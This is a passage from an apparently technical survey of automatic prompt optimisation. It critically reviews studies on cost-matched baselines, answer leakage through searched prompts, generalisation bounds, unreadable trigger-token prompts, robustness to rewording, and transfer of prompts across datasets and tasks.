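Chen first replaced the reinforcement learning in StablePrompt with this control. On six standard classification tasks, the control reached 77.1% and the original StablePrompt 76.7%. A run with the control cost $1.93 instead of $5.96 because it could use a cheaper graphics card. Reinforcement learning did better by 1.8 points on general knowledge questions and by 4.4 points on inferring instructions from examples. The 4.4-point gap closed when the control ran for 100 passes through the training data instead of 30.

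On six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, the control matched GEPA's average accuracy with 1,761 runs of the task model per task, compared with 3,936 for GEPA. GEPA scored six points higher on HotpotQA, where each question requires several documents, but the control made up the difference on other tasks.

This comparison has the fault it was meant to expose. On HoVer, the task of finding evidence for claims, the control did poorly with a small budget, so Chen reported a longer run of 7,068 queries, about as many as GEPA used. Raising the budget after seeing a poor score favours the control. The comparison with GEPA also rests on a single seed. Still, the control is easy to run, and an optimiser that can't beat it with the same number of queries is not worth the extra complexity.

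### Gains that hold up, and rankings that change

Some gains hold up under repeated measurement. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to improve the prompt of a mental-health chatbot that was already in use. They compared old and new prompts on real users in eight successive trials. Each trial was too noisy to show much by itself, but together they showed a statistically robust rise in the share of users who came back the next day. This is good evidence that the new prompts changed users' behaviour, though a user's return doesn't prove that the chatbot helped. In the same study, the best of three search strategies varied across three benchmarks.

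Skipping optimisation can also be misleading. When a company compares models for a job, it often gives them all the same prompt, which may suit one model better than another. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) ranked five models on three public benchmarks and five tasks from the software company SAP, before and after optimising the prompt for each model.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. Five models make ten pairs, so a tau of 0.4 means three pairs reversed. When they optimised the instructions alone, tau averaged 0.23. The highest score on each task also rose.

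Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a model for an application should first optimise the prompt for each candidate. The argument is sound, but they ran each optimisation only once, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise, especially between models with similar scores. A fair comparison would repeat the optimisation for each model, then compare the models, each with its best prompt, on held-out data.

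### Whether stronger models gain less

A model that already follows instructions well and reasons without being asked leaves less for a prompt to fix. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no statistically significant gain from structured prompt search on leading reasoning models, and one kind of search was so unstable that accuracy fell to 13% with some random seeds. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 141 optimisation runs on chess puzzles with eight models. None of the methods raised GPT-5.6's average score, but Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small model, improved enough to overtake two models that had started ahead of it.

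Stronger models don't always gain less from prompt optimisation. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 12.2 points and Qwen3 8B's by 9.7, although GPT-4.1 mini had started higher. GEPA also raised the score of GPT-6, a much stronger model, by 14 points on financial analysis, where the structured search in *Compile as Hypothesis* had found no room for improvement.

Whether prompt optimisation helps depends on why the model fails, which is only partly a matter of how strong the model is. Optimisers often add general advice, such as to reason step by step, which current models hardly need. A company's rule about which complaints count as urgent can still help a strong model, because no model can guess it. If the model lacks knowledge of the subject, *Compile as Hypothesis* recommends retrieving documents or using a larger model rather than searching for a prompt.

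### What the model knew and what the search taught it

A prompt may score higher because it draws out more of what the model already knew, or because it carries over information from the training examples used to optimise it. Jiang et al. treated accuracy on factual questions as a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because a model may fail to give a fact it knows when the prompt is bad. A better prompt brings the estimate closer to the truth, but only if the prompt doesn't supply answers itself.

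Zhong and colleagues found that AutoPrompt's lead over hand-written prompts shrank when they split facts into easy and hard ones. They also tested whether prompts can supply answers themselves. To do this, they searched for prompts on copies of BERT with random numbers in place of either all the weights or only the token embeddings.

When all the weights were random, AutoPrompt's prompts got 0% of the facts right. OptiPrompt's vectors got 19.9% right, as many as fine-tuning the same random model did. When only the embeddings were random, AutoPrompt found some successful prompts. Its prompt for the continent that a place belongs to was right 57.5% of the time, entirely by giving the most common answer, Antarctica.

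The trained BERT showed the same tendency. For six of the 41 relations, AutoPrompt's prompts made it give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for the position a person held produced "bishop" every time, although Shin and colleagues had barred the answers themselves from the prompts. Asked for the continent of Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, BERT answered "Antarctica" with both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt. Even a small change to readable text can skew the answers. Adding "a" to the hand-written prompt "has the position of ____" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, compared with a correct share of 27.3%.

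Shin and colleagues could reply that their prompts are too small to hold many facts. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 carry about 74 bits, roughly as much as nine typed characters, and the 0% on the random model suggests that such prompts supply very little information by themselves. BERT may also know many of the easy facts, which are only those that could be guessed from the training data. Hand-written prompts, which used no training data, already got 41.5% of them right.

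This reply is only partly convincing. Zhong and colleagues point out that searching on a random model is harder, so the 0% may understate what a prompt can learn. And 74 bits are plenty to push a model towards one answer, which helps a lot on this test, where always giving the most common answer scores 22.0%. For any single fact, the method can't show whether BERT remembered the answer or the prompt favoured it. AutoPrompt's overall score is therefore weak evidence about BERT's knowledge, and its small lead on the hard facts is better evidence.

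Rewritten instructions can be hundreds of words long, which leaves room for whole answers. This is useful if the answers are general rules, but misleading if they are copies of particular examples. Mitra and Mahmud searched their 19 final prompts for runs of eight words copied from the benchmark examples. They found none in 16 prompts, and only a stock mathematical phrase or an answer template in the other three. This check takes little effort, but it misses paraphrases.

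### What a mathematical guarantee can promise

A generalisation bound limits how wrong a prompt can be on new inputs, using only the examples from the search. The idea is that a search has less room to fit itself to luck if it chooses prompts that were likely from the start. For a single chosen prompt $z$, a standard version, leaving out a small technical correction, is

$$R(z) \;\le\; \hat{R}(z) + \sqrt{\frac{-\log P(z) + \log (m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

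Here $R(z)$ is the true error rate of prompt $z$, and $\hat{R}(z)$ is its error rate on $m$ examples. $P(z)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text, fixed before anyone looks at those examples. The bound fails with probability at most $\delta$.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for prompts to detect hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The short prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a $-\log P$ of 17.4. With 160 examples and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula adds 28 points to the measured error. A 30-word definition of hate speech had a $-\log P$ of 83.3 and adds 53 points. Five trigger tokens drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a $-\log P$ of 54 and add 44 points, more than the short prompt, because a string of unrelated tokens is less probable.

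Madras and colleagues used a different version of the bound and had the search minimise it instead of the error alone. Their best bound guaranteed, with 90% confidence, an error below 46.8%. The error on test data was 11.2%. Getting a bound under 50% from so few examples is an achievement, since bounds in this field often exceed 100%, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to rely on a prompt. Testing the prompt on 160 new examples would estimate an error of 11% to within about five points. Earlier bounds for image classification were much tighter but needed far more data.

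The bound may be more useful as a guide for the search. Prompts chosen with it, using a language model that had been told about the task, had test errors of 10.4% and 11.2%, compared with 14.1% for the prompt chosen for accuracy alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so Madras and colleagues treat the improvement as promising but not proven. When two prompts score about the same, choosing the shorter and more natural one has no downside.

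## Unreadable prompts and small changes of wording

Token searches rarely return text that a person would write, because the score they maximise does not measure readability. Readable prompts are also a tiny fraction of the possible ones. If only 20 tokens would continue the text naturally at each of five positions, there are $20^5$, or 3.2 million, natural-sounding prompts, about one in $10^{17}$ of all five-token sequences. A search that ignores readability will almost never find one unless readable prompts score far better than the rest.

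### What a readable prompt costs

Deng and colleagues also tested RLPrompt with a constraint meant to make its prompts readable. At each position, they limited its network to the 20 tokens that were most probable under GPT-2 given the prompt so far. The task was again to reverse the sentiment of Yelp reviews with GPT-2 XL.

Readability was measured by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns high probabilities to a text's tokens. A perplexity of 82 means that a typical token had a probability of one in 82.

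| RLPrompt | Prompt perplexity | Content | Style | Fluency of the output | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 254,000 | 72.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 61.4 |
| Readable prompts only | 82 | 52.4 | 96.2 | 94.6 | 46.7 |

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a prompt's perplexity would be about 50,000 if the model gave every token the same probability. The unrestricted prompts averaged five times that, but their perplexity varied enormously.

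The restriction lowered $J$, the combined score, by 14.7 points, which put RLPrompt below the hand-written prompts' average of 53.4. Almost all of the loss was in content. One of the readable prompts was "I love my life (", which sets a positive mood but has no instruction to keep the review's meaning.

A good prompt doesn't have to be gibberish, however. The best hand-written prompt slightly outperformed those found by the unrestricted search, but it used about 20 tokens to describe the task in English. Five tokens are too few for that, so the experiment measures how much performance drops when a prompt must be both readable and very short.

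Even the unreadable prompts contain words that suit the task. Deng and colleagues noticed that prompts for rating reviews often included "Absolutely", "Totally" or "downright", and that prompts for sorting news included "News" and "Reports". They then tried placing such words by hand between the film review and the blank.

| Words in the prompt | RoBERTa large | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|
| downright | 80.6 | 86.7 |
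| Really downright | 90.4 | 89.1 |
| Absolutely | 91.7 | 87.8 |
| Absolutely Absolutely | 89.2 | 72.3 |
| Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute | 92.7 | 73.8 |

On RoBERTa, the one-word prompt "Absolutely" came within a point of the 92.5% accuracy that RLPrompt's five-token prompts averaged. Repeating the word cut GPT-2's accuracy by 15.5 points. Capital letters and leading spaces also changed the effect of these words, so anyone copying a searched prompt should copy it exactly. Some prompts contained no sensible words, such as "imentariesariesaryary", which sorted news by topic with 80% accuracy.

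### Which tokens do the work

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined unreadable prompts token by token. They let a frozen model continue a passage from Wikipedia, then searched for ten tokens that would make it write exactly the same continuation. They used a variant of GCG, a successor to AutoPrompt that considers token replacements at every position in each round. The main results come from 208 prompts for Pythia 6.9B, a left-to-right model with 6.9 billion weights, and five other models gave similar results.

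They removed tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average, so about a fifth of all tokens were unnecessary. Almost half of the removed tokens were digits, punctuation, pieces of code and the like, compared with a quarter of those that stayed. The search has to fill ten positions even when fewer would do, which probably explains some of the unnecessary tokens.

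The prompt's last token could almost never be removed, and it usually leads naturally into the continuation. The pair it forms with the next token was about as common in the model's training text as pairs in ordinary writing, whereas most pairs inside the prompts never occurred there. In one example, an unreadable prompt that includes the word "critics" ends with an opening quotation mark, and the model continues with a verdict on a film.

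Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, but some had so many that the average was 303. The paper uses "filler" for a token with many substitutes and "keyword" for a token with few. Substitutes for a keyword tended to have a related meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Replacing a token sometimes changed only the matching part of the output. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed a phrase about the largest city in Arizona to one about the largest city in Canada.

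According to the abstract, human experts can reliably identify the most influential tokens. The experts were the four researchers themselves, who marked each token as important or not after seeing both the prompt and its continuation. The tokens they marked as important had a median of two substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. All four agreed on 63% of a sample of 50 tokens. So people who know what a prompt does can roughly identify the tokens responsible. The study didn't test whether the experts could predict a prompt's effect from the prompt alone, as someone checking an unfamiliar prompt would need to.

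### What happens inside the model

Three of the same researchers, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), had earlier studied the internal activity of two OPT models in *Unnatural language processing*. These left-to-right models have 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. The researchers prompted them for the LAMA facts using hand-written prompts, AutoPrompt's tokens and OptiPrompt's vectors. The table gives the averages for the larger model. Output entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few answers.

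| | Hand-written | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.8 | 46.1 | 58.0 |
| Prompt perplexity | 400 | 30,300 | – |
| Output entropy | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

Kervadec and colleagues take the lower entropy as a sign that searched prompts make the model's confidence better justified, but they didn't measure whether the confident answers were correct. A prompt that pushes the model towards one common answer, as some of AutoPrompt's prompts did on BERT with "Antarctica" and "bishop", would also lower the entropy.

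They also compared which of the model's units each prompt switched on. A unit is a single number inside a layer, and they counted it as on when it was above zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. A simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from the activity in any layer. The overlap between different kinds tended to be higher in the larger model, so the difference may shrink with model size.

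The paper tentatively concludes that only natural language activates the parts of the model that process language. The units typical of hand-written prompts responded to ordinary words, while those typical of searched prompts responded more to code, punctuation and odd characters. This evidence is weaker than the overlap results, because only four units in each model met the paper's criterion for being typical of AutoPrompt's prompts.

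Both studies suggest that a model largely ignores part of an unreadable prompt. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete a fifth of the tokens. In the smaller OPT model, attention (the mechanism that weighs the tokens read so far) concentrated on fewer tokens with searched prompts than with hand-written ones. The studies differ on whether these prompts are a special case. The unit activity suggests that the model processes them separately from ordinary text, but Rakotonirina and colleagues found much the same behaviour with ordinary text. On average, they could delete 61% of an ordinary passage without changing the continuation, and the last token mattered most there too.

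These findings are compatible, because a model can use different units for two kinds of prompt and still ignore many tokens and depend on the last one in both cases. The studies also used different tasks, recalling facts in one and reproducing a particular sentence in the other.

### Shuffling, deleting and editing

Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, tested how robust AutoPrompt's prompts are. They had RoBERTa large label sentence pairs from two collections, CommitmentBank and MNLI, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For each collection, they used 200 training examples at a time to find four prompts of ten trigger tokens each.

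They compared these with a hand-written template and then changed both in the same ways. The table gives accuracy.

| Change to the prompt | AutoPrompt, CommitmentBank | AutoPrompt, MNLI | Template, CommitmentBank | Template, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 37.7 | 95.1 | 65.5 |
| Tokens shuffled | 54.2 | 34.3 | 92.7 | 59.3 |
| One token deleted (range over positions) | 59.4 to 65.6 | 36.6 to 37.9 | 93.3 to 96.0 | 55.4 to 65.4 |
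| Last seven tokens deleted (all three for the template) | 51.3 | 36.5 | 94.6 | 52.6 |

One sentence in the paper gives 54.2% and 92.7% as the original CommitmentBank scores, but the paper's tables list these as the scores after shuffling.

Shuffling the prompt tokens lowered AutoPrompt's score on CommitmentBank by 14 points and the template's by only 2.4. This doesn't show that readable prompts are less sensitive to shuffling, because the template's only prompt tokens are a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma. Ishibashi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model's weights with the template, so the model had already learned the task, and it scored 94.6% on CommitmentBank with all three marks removed.

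*Evil twins* has a fairer comparison, using frozen models. Shuffling the tokens of an unreadable prompt reduced the BLEU overlap with the original continuation from 100 to 3, and shuffling an ordinary passage stripped of unneeded tokens reduced it to 2. Keeping the last token in place raised these scores only to 6 and 3. Token order therefore matters in both kinds of text, so the unreadable prompts are more than lists of keywords. Some of their tokens probably belong together, like the pieces of a single word.

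Ishibashi and colleagues describe AutoPrompt's prompts as highly sensitive to deletion in their abstract, but as relatively robust in their conclusion. On CommitmentBank, "sensitive" is the better description, since deleting a single token lowered the score by between 2.7 and 8.9 points. Their test of deleting tokens at random is hard to interpret because it gave 56.7% with one token missing, while the average over the ten possible deletions is 62.9%.

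AutoPrompt's prompts scored only 37.7% on MNLI, where guessing among three roughly equally common labels gives 33%, so shuffling them could not lower accuracy much. On CommitmentBank, always answering "contradiction" would be right about half the time, and the shuffled prompts did barely better. That test also had only 56 sentence pairs, so each pair changes a single prompt's accuracy by 1.8 points.

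Ishibashi and colleagues also had two people edit the input sentences instead of the prompt. Some edits left the correct answer unchanged and others reversed it. For example, if a passage mentions a family's eldest boy, "only had daughters" and "did not have sons" both contradict it, but "had a boy" follows from it.

| Inputs | AutoPrompt, CommitmentBank | AutoPrompt, MNLI | Template, CommitmentBank | Template, MNLI |
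|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.5 | 40.5 | 95.5 | 71.0 |
| Edited, same answer | 55.5 | 43.2 | 93.0 | 66.7 |
| Edited, answer reversed | 42.3 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 61.2 |

The paper concludes that AutoPrompt is more robust than fine-tuning because it lost a smaller share of its accuracy when edits reversed the correct answers. But AutoPrompt also started with lower accuracy. On CommitmentBank it started 41 points below the fine-tuned model, and both ended at about 42%. On MNLI the fine-tuned model was still 22 points ahead after the edits.

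### Prompts that have nothing to do with the task

Readable prompts can also work without describing the task. In 2022, Webson and Pavlick reported that models did well even with irrelevant or misleading instructions. The models had been lightly fine-tuned, so they could learn the task through changes to their weights, whatever the instruction was.

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, got a similar result with frozen models. They had Qwen3.5 27B write readable prompts about personas, rituals or styles, and rejected any that contained words related to the task, so a prompt for mathematics couldn't mention numbers or equations. The search scored 24 prompts, had the model write 24 variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. The table compares the results, averaged over seven benchmarks, with those from a standard request for step-by-step reasoning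 and from PromptWizard, an instruction optimiser.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5 0.8B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step request | 43.8 | 35.9 | 49.4 | 59.8 |
| PromptWizard | 39.6 | 34.1 | 58.1 | 68.0 |
| Unrelated prompt | 42.7 | 37.7 | 57.8 | 73.2 |

Some of the standard prompts had suspiciously low scores. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5 27B scored 54% with one of them and 92% with an unrelated prompt. A model of this size should find such problems easy, so much of the gap probably comes from the format or length of its answers. Batorski and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues, which argues that strict answer matching can exaggerate how sensitive models are to prompts.

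A test with gibberish prompts also suggests that format matters. These prompts contained only enough English to specify how to give the answer. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55.2% with gibberish, 54.4% with a readable but unrelated prompt and 41.1% with the best standard prompt.

A readable prompt can also have effects that aren't obvious from its wording, so reading a prompt is a useful check but can't replace testing it. Batorski and colleagues searched for prompts about being first that didn't mention answer options. With these prompts, Qwen3.5 27B chose option A on 99.7% of the science questions, compared with 92.2% when told directly to pick the first answer and 57% with gibberish prompts.

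Two papers suggest that models can make use of instructions with few or no legible words. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that models often still translated correctly when typing errors made the instruction illegible to people. The language names and the sentence to translate stayed intact, which probably made the task clear. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), models fine-tuned on unreadable versions of instructions performed about as well as models fine-tuned on the normal versions.

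### How much wording matters to newer models

Small changes of wording or layout could greatly affect earlier chat models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews work from 2024 that found gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats that had the same meaning but differed in details such as separators, capitals and spacing. For Llama 2 70B, the gap between the best and worst prompt reached 45 points. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study of 11 classification tasks in which adding a space or a polite phrase could change a model's predictions.

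Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured the effect on 13 models by rewording the questions rather than the instructions. They checked automatically that each paraphrase kept the meaning, and they removed randomness from the models' answers. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, despite many changes on individual questions. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics.

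| Test | Accuracy, original wording | Average over all wordings | Original verdict differs from the usual one | Verdict varies between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 |

On SimpleQA, rewording lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but almost a third of the questions got different verdicts depending on the wording. Accuracy changed little because gains and losses mostly cancelled out, and because some of the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

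A few of the paraphrases may also have changed the question, since people who checked a sample agreed with the automatic check only 92 to 98% of the time. This could explain part of the drop in GSM8K scores, where even the strongest models lost four to six points. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family, which are well behind the best current ones.

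Faghih and colleagues also tried a remedy, having the model reword the question several times before answering. On SimpleQA, six of seven models then gave more correct answers, but often many more wrong ones too. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often.

Evidence from late 2026 is limited and mixed. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe a creature from another planet and scores how novel it is. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 for novelty with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. But the rewordings weren't all equivalent, because one added that the creature had evolved on its planet.

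By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models across 262 reworded prompts about which problem to deal with first. Judges had rejected 23 other rewordings before the test. The study measured the overall rate of one kind of choice, so individual answers may still have changed. Wording probably matters more for open-ended requests, such as inventing a creature.

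### Testing a prompt before relying on it

A few tests can show how much a prompt's accuracy depends on its exact wording. They should use labelled examples that were not used in the search. The winning prompt's score on the search examples is partly luck, so almost any change to the prompt looks worse on them.

1. **Delete.** Remove each token in turn and measure accuracy again. In a readable instruction, remove phrases instead. If accuracy holds, keep the shorter prompt.
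2. **Shuffle.** Reorder the tokens about ten times, then do the same with the last token fixed. In a readable instruction, reorder the sentences.
3. **Paraphrase.** For a readable prompt, write five to ten versions and have a person check that they mean the same. Vary the layout too, including line breaks, colons and capitals.
4. **Report the spread.** Give the original accuracy, the average and lowest accuracy over the variants, and the share of inputs whose answer changed.

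Testing five deletions and ten shuffles of a five-token prompt on 200 examples takes 3,000 queries. It is also worth rerunning the unchanged prompt if the model's answers vary between runs. At 85% accuracy on 200 examples, the standard error is 2.5 points, so small differences between variants mean little.

The spread of scores across paraphrases can change which prompt is the better choice. Suppose prompt A scores 88% as written but averages 81% over its paraphrases and falls to 70% with the worst of them. Prompt B scores 85%, averages 84% and never falls below 82%. A is better only if its text and layout will stay exactly the same, so B is safer if other people will edit the prompt or a program will insert it into a longer one.

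If another model grades the outputs, the grader's prompt also needs to be tested with different wordings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies six ways the wording of such prompts varies, including how they describe the judge's role. An apparent gain that disappears when the grader's instructions change is weak evidence that the searched prompt is better.

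## Using the prompt on other data and other tasks

People reuse a prompt on new examples from the same source, on another dataset for the same task, or on another task. A held-out test set shows how well the prompt will work on new examples from the same source, provided the source doesn't change. A company that searches for a prompt using this year's customer emails may effectively have a different dataset next year, because its products and customers have changed.

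### Another dataset for the same task

Ishibashi and colleagues used two datasets of sentence pairs, CommitmentBank and MNLI, and tested AutoPrompt's prompts from each dataset on the other. They did the same with models they had fine-tuned on each dataset.

| | Accuracy on CommitmentBank | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt, searched on CommitmentBank | 68.3 | 36.1 |
| AutoPrompt, searched on MNLI | 42.9 | 37.7 |
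| Fine-tuned on CommitmentBank | 95.1 | 43.4 |
| Fine-tuned on MNLI | 43.8 | 65.5 |

They measured the loss with a "rate of degradation", which compares a prompt's accuracy on the new dataset with its accuracy on the dataset it came from:

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on the new dataset}}{\text{accuracy on the original dataset}}$$

For the prompts from CommitmentBank this is 1 − 36.1/68.3 = 0.47, an apparent loss of almost half their accuracy on MNLI. The figure is this high because AutoPrompt does badly on MNLI whatever data it searches on. Prompts searched on MNLI itself reach only 37.7%, 1.6 points more than the prompts from CommitmentBank.

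The measure is also misleading in the other direction. The paper gives 0.12 for the prompts that moved from MNLI to CommitmentBank, but its own formula gives −0.14, because accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. Despite this rise, the prompts scored 25.4 points lower than prompts searched on CommitmentBank, and lower than always answering "contradiction" would have.

The formula mixes up two things, how well a prompt transfers and how hard each dataset is. A better measure uses only the new dataset:

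$$\text{loss} = \text{accuracy of a prompt searched on the new data} - \text{accuracy of the old prompt}$$

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that MNLI is the better dataset to learn from, but by this measure CommitmentBank is better. The prompts lost only 1.6 points on MNLI, but their accuracy was already close to the level of guessing, about 33%. The fine-tuned models lost 22.1 points on MNLI and 51.3 on CommitmentBank, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to trigger tokens.

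#### A larger comparison

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, compared prompts in this fairer way. They ran APE with GPT-3.5 on 16 datasets from six tasks, then tested each prompt on the other datasets for its task. The loss was often small. On ANLI, a harder relative of MNLI, prompts from MNLI scored 45.4% and prompts from ANLI itself 46.0%. Some other moves had much larger effects:

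| Optimised on | Used on | Score | Score of prompts optimised on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipkart reviews | Yelp reviews | 69.1 | 79.7 |
| Yelp reviews | Flipkart reviews | 78.4 | 85.1 |
| Amazon reviews | Flipkart reviews | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 71.2 | 80.1 |
| OpenbookQA | SocialIQA | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| DROP, answers that are numbers | DROP, answers that are phrases | 20.1 | 63.1 |
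| DROP, answers that are phrases | DROP, answers that are numbers | 57.7 | 51.9 |

DROP consists of questions about a passage, and its scores measure overlap with the correct answer. The 43-point loss probably arose because APE's optimiser model received only numerical answers and wrote instructions to answer with a number.

In three rows of the table, prompts from another dataset did better on the new data than prompts optimised on that data, though those from Amazon reviews led by only half a point. Li and colleagues suggest that varied data produce more general prompts, and OpenbookQA does have the most varied wording of their three commonsense datasets. For reviews, prompts usually transferred best between datasets with similar wording and a similar mix of labels. Neither measure explained the results on every task.

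The Yelp scores of prompts optimised on Flipkart had a standard deviation of 8.7 points over five runs, compared with 0.7 for prompts optimised on Yelp. It therefore makes sense to keep several good prompts from a search and test them all on the new data.

#### Searching with the new data in mind

Li and colleagues also developed GPO, a method for using new, unlabelled data. GPO generates several prompts from the labelled source data and has the model label the new inputs with each prompt. It keeps the inputs whose labels enough prompts agree on, adds them to the source data and runs APE on the combined set.

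On OpenbookQA, this method raised the score of SocialIQA prompts from 71.2% to 78.7%, close to the 80.1% from true labels. On Flipkart the gain was smaller, from 78.4% to 80.5%. On DROP's phrase answers the score rose only from 20.1 to 27.7, and a simple hand-written prompt reached 37.1. The method closed less than a fifth of the gap to prompts optimised with true labels there, compared with more than four-fifths on OpenbookQA. Wrong labels probably explain the poor result on DROP, since the automatic labels were 94.2% correct on Flipkart and 84.3% on OpenbookQA, but only 3.7% on the phrase answers.

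*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for the prompt with the best worst-case score over a range of possible changes in the data, rather than the best average score on the data at hand.

Another way to make a prompt transfer better is to leave out overly specific rules. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for counting objects, where "list each item before giving the total" applies to every input but "count tomatoes as vegetables" helps with only a few. Instruction optimisers that work from mistakes tend to accumulate rules of the second kind. TextReg discards criticism that applies only to particular examples, and when a revision makes the prompt much longer or narrower, it asks for a shorter or more general one.

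Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They also tested prompts optimised on GSM8K on two other sets of arithmetic problems. TextGrad's prompts did worse than an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. On the five-object puzzles, Phi-3.5 Mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 46.1% with TextGrad and 57.0% with the ordinary request. TextReg beat the ordinary request in 21 of the 24 combinations, though often by less than a point. The four test models were different from the one used in the search, so the losses can't be attributed to the change of data alone.

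### Soft prompts as a starting point

In early work, Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts beat fine-tuning on textbook questions, and they also compared the two methods on detecting paraphrases. When tuned on pairs of questions from the website Quora and tested on pairs of sentences from news articles, the soft prompt scored 76.3% and the fine-tuned model 73.1%. With the datasets swapped, the soft prompt scored 75.4% and the fine-tuned model 74.9%. These figures compare the two methods on new data, so they don't show how much accuracy either one lost by changing datasets.

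*SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021) uses the soft prompt from one task as the starting point for tuning on another. The researchers first tuned a prompt for T5 base, which has 220 million weights, on the eight tasks of GLUE, a collection of language tests. Starting from this prompt raised the average score on SuperGLUE from 66.6 to 73.2. The paper reports a larger gain of 10.1 points, but that figure compares a long run of the new method with a short run of the old one.

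Results depend on the source task. Starting from translation tasks gave 65.3, slightly worse than starting from scratch, and mixing all 56 available datasets gave only 67.9. Vu and colleagues tested 160 pairs of source and target tasks. The largest improvement came from tuning an MNLI prompt on CommitmentBank, which raised the score from 92.7 to 97.0.

AutoPrompt's tokens did badly in the same transfer from MNLI to CommitmentBank. The two studies used different models and methods, and they also reused the prompts differently. Ishibashi and colleagues used their tokens unchanged, while Vu and colleagues continued tuning on CommitmentBank's 250 training examples. An old prompt can be a good starting point for a search even if it works badly unchanged.

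Vu and colleagues also found a way to choose a source task without trying them all. They tuned a prompt briefly on the new task and looked for existing prompts with similar vectors. Starting from the most similar one raised the average score over ten small tasks from 74.7 to 76.7. Trying all 48 existing prompts and keeping the best for each task gave 80.7, though picking the highest of 48 scores biases this figure upward.

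*Exploring the Impact of Model Scaling on Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) found that soft prompts and similar methods tuned on one task generally worked on other tasks of the same type without further tuning, but did poorly on other types of task, in both small and large models.

### Another task

Written instructions with detailed rules can fail completely on a different task. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) describes a version of GEPA in which a model compares the outputs of the old and new prompts to decide whether to accept a revision. The researchers optimised prompts for Qwen3 8B on four tasks and tested each prompt on all four.

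| Prompt optimised on | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.3 | 81.1 | 10.0 | 46.6 |
| IFBench | 6.4 | 86.7 | 12.0 | 52.5 |
| HoVer | 4.4 | 76.7 | 64.0 | 52.7 |
| PUPA | 3.4 | 63.9 | 0.0 | 70.4 |

HotpotQA and HoVer both involve gathering evidence from several documents, yet the HotpotQA prompt scored only 10.0 on HoVer. Part of the loss comes from the test, because the researchers joined the prompts for a program's separate steps into one before moving it. They attribute the high scores on IFBench to its lenient scoring. The table lacks the scores of a plain instruction on each task, so it can't show whether the moved prompts lowered scores or merely failed to raise them.

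*EEVEE* (2026) does include that comparison. It tested prompts learned on four benchmarks, including a programming test, on another programming test, MBPP. The model scored 69.3 without a learned prompt, 70.4 with EEVEE's, 68.2 with GEPA's and 67.5 with those of a method called ACE. The learned prompts made little difference on this similar task, and two of the three methods slightly lowered the score.

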